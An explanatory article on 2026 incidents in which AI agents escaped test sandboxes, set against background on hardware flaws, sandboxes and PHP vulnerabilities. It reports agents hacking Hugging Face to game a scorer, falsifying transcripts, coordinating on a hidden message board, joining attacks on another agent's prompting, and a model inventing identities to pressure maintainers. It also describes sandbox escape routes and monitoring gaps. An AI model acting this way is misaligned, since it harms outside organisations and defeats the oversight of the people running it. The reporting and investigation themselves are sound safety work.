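# Sam Altman's October 2026 warning about AI, hardware-level security bugs and sandboxes

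## What hardware-level bugs and sandboxes are

In October 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, warned that AI models were finding hardware-level security bugs that nobody had expected, and that the models were becoming hard to confine to sandboxes. A sandbox is a restricted environment that developers use to stop a program or AI model from affecting anything outside it.

The two warnings are closely linked because nearly every sandbox depends on the computer's hardware to enforce its limits. A flaw in a chip can therefore break a sandbox even if the sandbox's software has no bugs.

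### The layers of a computer

Engineers usually describe a computer as a stack of layers, each of which relies on the one beneath it.

| Layer | What it is | What it relies on the layer below to do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A program such as a browser or a web server | Keep other programs out of its memory and files |
| Operating system | Windows, Linux or macOS; its core, the kernel, controls memory, files and devices | Behave like a complete machine, closed to any other operating system on the same hardware |
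| Hypervisor | The software that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine and should be isolated from each other | Start the machine in a known state, with no hostile code already running |
| Firmware | Software stored in a device that starts and controls it, beneath the operating system | Carry out each instruction as the processor's manual describes |
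| Microcode | Low-level instructions built into the processor, which break complicated operations into simple steps | Perform those steps correctly and hold data without changing it |
| Silicon | The circuits of the processor and memory chips | There is no layer below, only physics |

Many personal computers run no hypervisor, so the operating system sits directly on the firmware. Each layer of the stack has authority over the layers above it, but instructions do not have to pass through every layer. When an application adds two numbers or reads from memory, the instruction runs directly on the processor without passing through the kernel. The kernel sets the limits in advance, and the processor enforces them. *Meltdown* (2018), by Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, explains that modern processors typically do this with a single bit attached to each page of memory, which determines whether ordinary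 programs can use that page or only the kernel can. If the processor applies the rule wrongly, the software above it cannot intervene and usually has no record of the error.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or security bug, is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. A researcher may find a vulnerability and never manage to develop an exploit for it. A patch is a change to software or firmware that removes a vulnerability or blocks its use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet because the maker does not know of it or has only just learned of it.

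Researchers who find a flaw commonly follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and publish only once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, normally allows 90 days. The private period protects users only as long as nobody else finds the flaw and uses it.

Once a flaw is public, people refer to it by its CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Meltdown, for instance, is CVE-2017-5754. Most flaws also receive a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10, where 9.0 or above is critical. Meltdown scored only 5.6 under version 3, even though it affected most of the world's personal computers. The formula measures how dangerous a flaw is on one machine, not how many machines have it. It also lowers the score if the attacker must already be able to run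 code on the target. That lower score is misleading for anyone running a sandbox, because a sandboxed program is already running code on the target.

### Why a flaw in silicon is harder to fix

A hardware-level bug is a flaw in a chip's design, physical behaviour or built-in microcode. News reports often also use the phrase for bugs in firmware and drivers (the programs an operating system uses to control devices such as graphics cards), but these are software. The distinction matters most when someone has to fix the bug.

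A driver flaw is the easiest of these to repair because the maker corrects the code and ships the fix in an ordinary update. Firmware takes longer because each manufacturer has to prepare a version for its own devices, and many owners never install it. Chipmakers can also change how some instructions behave by issuing new microcode, which the firmware or the operating system loads each time the machine starts.

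An update cannot change a chip's physical circuits. If new microcode cannot work around the fault, the remaining options are to turn off the faulty feature, rewrite the software that runs on the chip to avoid the fault, or design a new chip and wait for people to buy it. Turning off a feature can slow the chip considerably, because designers usually add features to improve performance. A new design takes years to reach the market, and the old chips stay in use for years afterward.

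### Meltdown and Spectre

The two best-known hardware-level bugs became public together on 3 January 2018, and both come from techniques that make processors fast. Fetching data from memory takes a processor far longer than calculating with it, so the processor carries out later instructions while it waits. Where a program could continue in either of two directions, the processor predicts one and follows it. If the work proves unnecessary or forbidden, the processor discards the results.

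A processor can leak information through work it does ahead of time and then discards, which designers had assumed was harmless. Data handled during that work can remain in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can infer something about the cache's contents by timing its own reads.

Meltdown let any program on an affected processor read the kernel's protected memory. The kernel usually keeps a map of all the machine's physical memory, so the program could read nearly everything in it, including other programs' data. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) lists passwords and encryption keys among the data an attacker might read. Lipp and colleagues reproduced the attack on seven Intel laptop and desktop processors and two kinds of Intel-based cloud server, reading memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second with an error rate of 0.02 per cent. They found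 affected Intel designs going back to at least 2010. Their attack failed on AMD and ARM processors, but they thought a faster version might succeed. Some ARM designs did turn out to have the flaw.

By luck, a software defence against Meltdown already existed. Researchers had built a patch called KAISER for a different problem, which was to stop programs from working out where the kernel sits in memory. KAISER removes almost all of the kernel from each program's memory map, and Meltdown cannot read memory that is not in the map. The makers of Windows, Linux and OS X all adopted versions of KAISER. The Linux version is called kernel page-table isolation, or KPTI. These patches work around the flaw without removing it. Because processors need a few kilobytes of kernel memory to stay in the map, *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) concludes that the patches never completely fixed Meltdown.

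The patch slows the computer because the processor now has to change maps whenever a program calls on the kernel, so programs that do this constantly suffer most. SlashGear's *Google Reveals CPU Security Flaw Meltdown And Spectre Details* cited both first reports of a slowdown of 30 per cent or more and Intel's assurance that the average user would lose at most 2 per cent. These figures do not strictly conflict, since the first was a warning about bad cases and the second concerned typical use, but Intel had an obvious interest in the lower number, and few patched machines were running yet.

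Fixing the hardware was no simpler. Lipp and colleagues considered turning off out-of-order execution, the feature at fault, but judged that the loss of speed would be "devastating". Making the processor finish each permission check before fetching any data would also work, but it would slow every read from memory. They preferred a new chip setting that would completely separate kernel memory from program memory, but this required new processors. Intel later sold processors with built-in protection against Meltdown, which was supposed to make KPTI unnecessary and restore the lost speed. *Fallout* (2019) showed that an ordinary program on these processors could still read some of the data the kernel had just written.

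Meltdown lets a program read memory that is off limits to it. Spectre is more widespread and has proved harder to remove. It lets an attacker make another program run instructions ahead of time that it should never have run, which causes that program to leak its own data. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) used this to read the whole memory of a test program. They also wrote code in JavaScript, the language in which websites send code to browsers, that read data from the browser running it. AMD at first disputed that its processors had the problem, according to SlashGear, but Kocher and colleagues confirmed it on AMD's Ryzen processors, Intel chips and the ARM-based chips in popular phones.

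KAISER does not protect against Spectre. Kocher and colleagues expected makeshift defences to help on particular processors, but thought a sound solution would need new processor designs and a clearer agreement between hardware and software makers about what a chip may leak. Google's *More details about mitigations for the CPU Speculative Execution issue* (2018) describes one makeshift defence, Retpoline, a method of rewriting programs so that one variant of the attack fails. It reports a "negligible impact on performance", though only for that variant and on Google's own systems. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, later published a notice about further flaws of the same family, which again let someone with an ordinary account read privileged data.

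Jann Horn (2018), a researcher at Project Zero, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. They were kept private for 216 days, compared with the team's usual 90. The parties had agreed to publish on 9 January, but Google published six days early. In a statement reprinted by the hardware site Guru3D, it explained that press reports and speculation were raising the risk that someone would exploit the flaws. By then, academic teams had independently reached overlapping results, which the Meltdown and Spectre papers describe.

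### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is older, and it stems more from the physics of memory chips than from their logic. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and manufacturers have packed these cells ever closer together. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that a program could change bits in neighbouring rows of cells by repeatedly accessing one row. They found the effect in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

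Meltdown and Spectre only let an attacker read data. Rowhammer can be worse because it lets a program change data it has no permission to write to. In 2015, researchers at Project Zero used it to take control of the kernel on a Linux machine from an ordinary program.

Intel applied for patents on countermeasures in 2012, so at least one large chipmaker was working on the problem well before the 2014 paper. For machines already in use, the main remedy was to recharge the memory cells more often, as Apple did through a firmware update in 2015. This uses more power and slows the machine somewhat, because the processor cannot use memory while it is recharging. It also makes bit flips rarer but does not rule them out. Manufacturers then built protection into the next generation of memory chips, but in 2020 academic researchers showed that they could still flip bits in many of those chips.

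### The kinds of sandbox

Developers put AI models in sandboxes mainly because models now act as agents, taking a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxed environments as the company's means of containing models during research. The sandbox encloses the place where the model's commands take effect: the files it can change, the programs it can start and the network connections it can open. The model itself generally runs outside the sandbox, on specialised processors elsewhere in a data centre.

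The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of restrictions on a process, which is a single running program. The operating system blocks certain requests from the program, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. Browsers confine web pages in this way. Such a sandbox relies on the kernel to block these requests correctly every time, and on all the layers beneath the kernel. After Spectre, Google could no longer count on keeping different websites' data apart within one process, so it changed its Chrome browser to put them in separate processes, which uses more memory.

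A container goes further and gives a group of processes its own view of files and network, so that they seem to have a machine to themselves. Containers start quickly, use few resources and are widely used. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel endangers every one of them. They also share the kernel's memory map. Lipp and colleagues ran Meltdown without restriction inside three common container systems, including Docker, and from one container could read the memory of the kernel and of every other container on the machine. No setting in the container software could have stopped the attack, because it only reads memory, which every program has to do. Lipp and colleagues singled out cheap hosting companies that separate customers only with containers as a particular concern.

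A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel controls only the simulated computer. To get further, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in something lower. Hypervisors have fewer points of attack than full operating systems, but they also have flaws. In 2008, Core Security Technologies found one in VMware Workstation, a widely used product, that let a program break out of its virtual machine, and another company later built a working exploit. Hardware-level bugs threaten virtual machines because those on the same server share its processor and memory. Meltdown exposed the memory of neighbouring virtual machines on one type of cloud system, in which guest operating systems share part of their memory map with the hypervisor. *Fallout* lists virtual machines among the targets of later attacks in the same family.

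A program that uses such a leak to read another program's memory is still in its sandbox, with the same permissions as before. It can escape only if what it reads is useful outside the sandbox, such as a password or access key. A Rowhammer-type flaw offers a more direct way out, because a program that can alter the kernel's data may be able to rewrite its own permissions.

The strictest sandbox is a separate physical machine with no network connection. Even if the program inside takes over everything down to the firmware, it shares no chip with anyone else and has no cable to send data through. The remaining risk comes from people who carry data in and out. Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010, is thought to have reached offline computers at an Iranian nuclear plant on USB drives. Isolation is especially expensive for AI developers because a leading model needs a data centre's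 worth of hardware to run. It also prevents an agent from doing much of the work people want from it, which requires the internet.

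## AI models that find bugs and leave their test environments, April to September 2026

In 2026, several AI models that were good at finding vulnerabilities got out of their sandboxes. The events behind Altman's remarks began with a model from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and ended in late September, when OpenAI halted its most advanced training for the second time in three months.

### Claude Mythos

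Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and attributed the skill to general progress in coding and reasoning.

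The same skill would help an attacker, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Within days, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise. Mythos completed the exercise in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence about companies that watch their systems closely.

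Mythos also got out of a sandbox during Anthropic's safety tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that a researcher learned of it from an email the model sent while the researcher was having lunch in a park. According to Anthropic, the model was instructed in the test to try to get out and send a message. It also posted details of its exploit on public websites, which nobody had instructed it to do.

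Later behavior was harder to attribute to instructions. In August the UK institute reported that Mythos had invented online identities to pressure an open-source project's volunteers into accepting malicious code, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### The test OpenAI was running in July

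The July incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Each task gives an agent a target program and names a vulnerability in it. The agent must use that vulnerability, and no other, to get a hidden piece of data called the flag. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the incident, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, that ExploitGym's creators estimated that roughly 30 to 40 per cent were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but their training had made them very persistent.

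The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first notice that, to measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters that block such work in its public products.

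Each agent worked on its own virtual computer in the cloud, with no direct internet connection and no authorised way to contact agents on other tasks. The agents could install software through an internal OpenAI service, which was connected to the internet so that it could fetch the software.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of activity before the end of the month, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

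In late June agents gained administrator access to the software service, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it failed. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day. They removed exposed credentials, closed one known route and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to erase the agents' messages. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

The ExploitGym runs began on 8 July. By that evening agents had again reached the internet and set up a new message board. On 9 July one of them, looking for ExploitGym answers, took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and the agents kept it as a base for later attacks. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

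On 11 July, agents used those credentials and zero-days in Hugging Face's software to start running their own commands on its servers. A day later they had administrator-level or similar access to several groups of machines and were collecting passwords and keys from servers in four regions. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of servers.

Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from between 9 and 13 July, and that the agents had access to internal credentials, a database, some code repositories and five customer datasets that appeared to contain test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped, but Dubach points out that the agents may still have been able to make one.

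Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of machines that supported the virtual computers in which the company ran its models' code. By then they controlled part of the system that confined them. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and stopped it on its own systems. It reported the attack to the police before it knew the source, and told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent seemed to be responsible. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to use a model from a leading US laboratory to help with the defence, but its restrictions on hacking got in the way, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

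OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The company began stopping the test runs that day, linked them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. In the announcement, OpenAI said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate about the alert, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI caught the attack in progress.

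The delay occurred because OpenAI already had monitors that read the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but had not switched them on for these tests. When it later ran its current monitors over the records, it found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

An update on 28 July added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The full technical report followed on 26 August. According to CyberScoop, the report concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

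### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers look at the evidence: Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, accepted no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what agents had done and written. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report.

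OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's AI scorer worked. Cotra told Patel that within four hours of setting up the board, the agents had devised and checked a method of producing the correct flag for any task. They carried on for days because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which says that an AI scorer also reads the agent's transcript to check whether it used the intended vulnerability. The agents expected to fail that check. OpenAI's first notice had instead described models that would go to extreme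 lengths to find the answers to a test.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The agents' worry about the scorer also led them to experiment with altering their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, and at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering. This is a problem for an investigation that relies on transcripts. It helps somewhat that the agents apparently did not alter their written reasoning, and that whenever this reasoning mentioned tampering, the target was the automated scorer and never a human reader.

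The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would be useful to the others. By working together, the agents did things that Wijk and colleagues thought even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

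Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but joined anyway. OpenAI describes one that stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. Others refused. A few left the board after seeing what it was for, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI lists the readiness to adopt other agents' goals as one of four causes of the incident, along with cheating, unauthorised communication and persistence at tasks that seemed impossible.

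The investigators set out the limits of their work. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text. They looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. There is therefore independent evidence of how the agents behaved towards Hugging Face, but the public relies mostly on OpenAI's account of the early signs in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster and the discovery on 19 July.

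### Doubts about OpenAI's account

Some critics suspected a publicity motive, arguing that warnings about dangerous AI also advertise how powerful it is. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) cited John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who saw a pattern going back to 2019. That year OpenAI described its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release, and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft followed.

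OpenAI may well have chosen its words with investors in mind, but its account is not the only evidence of the attack. Hugging Face had announced the break-in and gone to the police before anyone linked it to OpenAI. A month later, Wijk and colleagues went through the transcripts and described the attack in far more detail than OpenAI had. The material they and OpenAI published in August was also unflattering to the company, since it showed that OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks.

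Others accepted the facts but questioned how remarkable they were. The security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not invented a new kind of hacking. He was struck that it combined several vulnerabilities and kept going into a live system, and he thought OpenAI had been "probably slightly reckless" to let it get that far. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to call the behaviour "rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

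Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor for OpenAI, disputed the claim that the test environment was "highly isolated". She told Booth that a sandbox connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed off, and compared it unfavourably with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI replied in its August account that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents had got through by combining previously unknown flaws. That only partly answers her criticism, because OpenAI had put the service within the agents' reach. The company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems.

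The most damaging criticism was that OpenAI had left out related incidents. An employee told Booth anonymously that these had "been happening for a while". On 20 July, a day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI had revealed that it had paused internal use of a new model after earlier incidents. Kahn and Forlini identified it as the same research model and reported that it had escaped from sandboxes in other tests, though without breaking into another company.

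On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective showed that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that people had edited the site about 20 times in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the matter and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. On 28 July it had said publicly that it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The wiki posts do not make that statement false, since filling an abandoned website is less serious than breaking into a company, but they show that much could stay out of public view while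 the statement remained true.

The law did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. Booth notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI does have rules of its own, in a voluntary policy called the Preparedness Framework. The highest level of danger in it is "Critical". For cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

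- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

At this level the policy commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

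Several safety experts thought the July models had already qualified. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, that a straightforward reading of the policy supported this view. Johnson thought OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise from the phrase "of all severity levels", because the Hugging Face attack may not have included the most severe kind of exploit, such as one that takes over an operating system's kernel. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question and kept GPT-5.6 Sol at the level below, "High".

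Two weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Some training and testing continued under the new requirements. The company stressed that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but this assurance covered only that incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that another internal model from the same family had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems in a separate test run, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

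On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that after the July incident the company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. "I think it is a good time to slow down," Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

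The slowdown was short, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, which it had previously been unable to rule out. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. The model had scored 100 per cent on a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of them in training, so it tried 20 newer ones, and during that test Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led trials, Astra also built a chain of exploits that broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

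OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company held that the framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic had handled Mythos quite differently in April. In August, Altman had spoken out against keeping powerful technology for a small group, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI halts Astra projects due to risks of cyber attacks* (2026).

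Part of OpenAI's case for release was a test modelled on the July attack. It gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment that contained tempting security weaknesses. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit those weaknesses in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself and based it on the previous incident, while the next escape happened in a different setting, a web-search exercise.

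### The September incident and the second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was learning to search for information using a stored copy of the web. It was not permitted to reach the live internet, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The agent could therefore get online for about two hours and 40 minutes. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false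 alarm. If this alert was top-priority, stopping the run took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

The known consequences were minor compared with July's, and OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than earlier ones. It worried the company because it contradicted an assumption in the safety case, the reasoned argument that a system is safe to run. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). According to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI decided never to resume training that model.

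OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September, then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Its released products kept working. The public learned of the escape and the pause on 25 September. In the same news cycle, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Neither case seemed to involve the release of non-public information. The evaluation group Transluce also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website,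 but OpenAI did not confirm this.

Politicians were already arguing over how to stop an AI system in an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would have left control of the kill switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models. President Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

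During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company reported fixing, and training resumed on 1 October. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

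### Whether a hardware flaw was to blame

The published explanations for the models' escapes point to causes other than chip flaws, as do those for several smaller incidents that came to light over the summer. An escape through a chip flaw would have connected Altman's two warnings much more closely.

| Incident | Cause given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | Previously unknown flaws in software, plus exposed credentials |
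| OpenAI models attack a real website during an outside company's test, July | Wrongly configured test environment |
| Anthropic models reach outside systems in three cases, disclosed in July and August | Wrongly configured networks at an outside tester |
| Meta model breaks into another organisation's system, disclosed in August | Wrong configuration by an outside tester |
| OpenAI research model reaches a public chatbot, September | Gap in network restrictions |

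In the second of these incidents, the testing company Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access and given them a fictional target to attack. The environment was in fact connected, and the target happened to share its name with a real website, which a model mistook for part of the exercise and attacked. OpenAI said the incident involved neither a sophisticated escape nor a zero-day. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. According to 北京商报, the two companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In one case, a model had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

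None of these explanations includes a hardware flaw; faulty software and careless settings were enough for the agents. The flaws that OpenAI's own agents found during the September pause are the least certain part of the record, since Reuters identifies only one of them. That one was also a software flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli.

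## The PHP flaws of October 2026

Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, two flaws in the programming language PHP led website owners around the world to take their sites offline. Researchers had found the flaws during a defensive audit that OpenAI paid for. They had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

### What PHP is and where the 70 per cent comes from

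PHP is an open-source programming language that has run websites since the 1990s. When someone visits a page, the website's server runs a PHP program that collects the necessary information and generates the page. Wikipedia uses PHP, as does WordPress, a publishing system behind more than 40 per cent of websites according to ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued* (2026).

Many reports of the flaws said that PHP runs about 70 per cent of the web. The estimate comes from W3Techs, which surveys the software that websites use. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) words it more carefully as roughly 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. The share among the other sites is unknown. The estimate also counts an abandoned blog and Wikipedia as one site each. It does not measure how many sites an attacker could have broken into, which depended on how each server ran PHP.

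### What the flaws allowed

Both flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server over the internet without logging in. Such code can usually read whatever the website can read, including its users' data. Security firms nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell. PHP's developers rated each flaw 9.2 out of 10 on version 4 of the CVSS scale, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*.

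*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, describes the flaws. The foundation is a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers.

| Flaw | What PHP did wrong | What researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-109618 | If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave internal data half prepared and later treat it as valid | Running code on servers that use mod_php with default settings, and on servers that use PHP-FPM by way of the website's own code |
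| CVE-2026-109619 | After a fatal error, PHP could hold on to a reference to memory from an earlier request, which a later request might then use | Crashing PHP, and running code on a server through one real application under mod_php |

Two common ways to run PHP are inside the Apache web server (mod_php) and in separate processes (PHP-FPM). The out-of-memory flaw was most dangerous under mod_php, where an attacker could trigger it before any of the website's own code ran. A login page or a check on visitors' input therefore could not have stopped the attack.

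Scribner reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, ranked the flaws among the most severe "arguably in software history". Wiz was among those who found them, so it had a reason to stress their importance. The demonstrations support the narrower claim that one common set-up was open to anyone by default, while others were at risk only under further conditions.

Both flaws involve memory, but they are software flaws. The memory chips stored data correctly, but PHP's code failed to track which data was still valid. The episode is evidence of how quickly AI can help people find and exploit bugs, but it neither supports nor weakens Altman's claim about hardware.

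### From an old clue to a working exploit

PHP's developers knew of the fault behind the first flaw before a report by the security firm Calif revealed how dangerous it was. *php2shell*, Calif's history of the discovery, goes back to 2004, when Stefan Esser, a researcher who now works with Calif, found the first way to attack PHP remotely through its memory limit. He did not release his exploit because he thought the flaw was too serious. In 2020 someone reported that PHP failed to clean up temporary files when it ran out of memory, but the report attracted little attention.

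A clearer sign came in 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external audit in years. A developer fixing one of Quarkslab's findings noticed the out-of-memory fault. According to the PHP Foundation, the developers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it, but they found no concrete way to do so and had other problems with obvious consequences to fix.

They also could not agree on a repair. Some options would have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to overload a site. Others required changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The security team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called this a "structural failure" and blamed the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions. Officials worked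 on several repairs after the audit, but users received none of them. Greig (2026) wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials took no action, which is slightly unfair.

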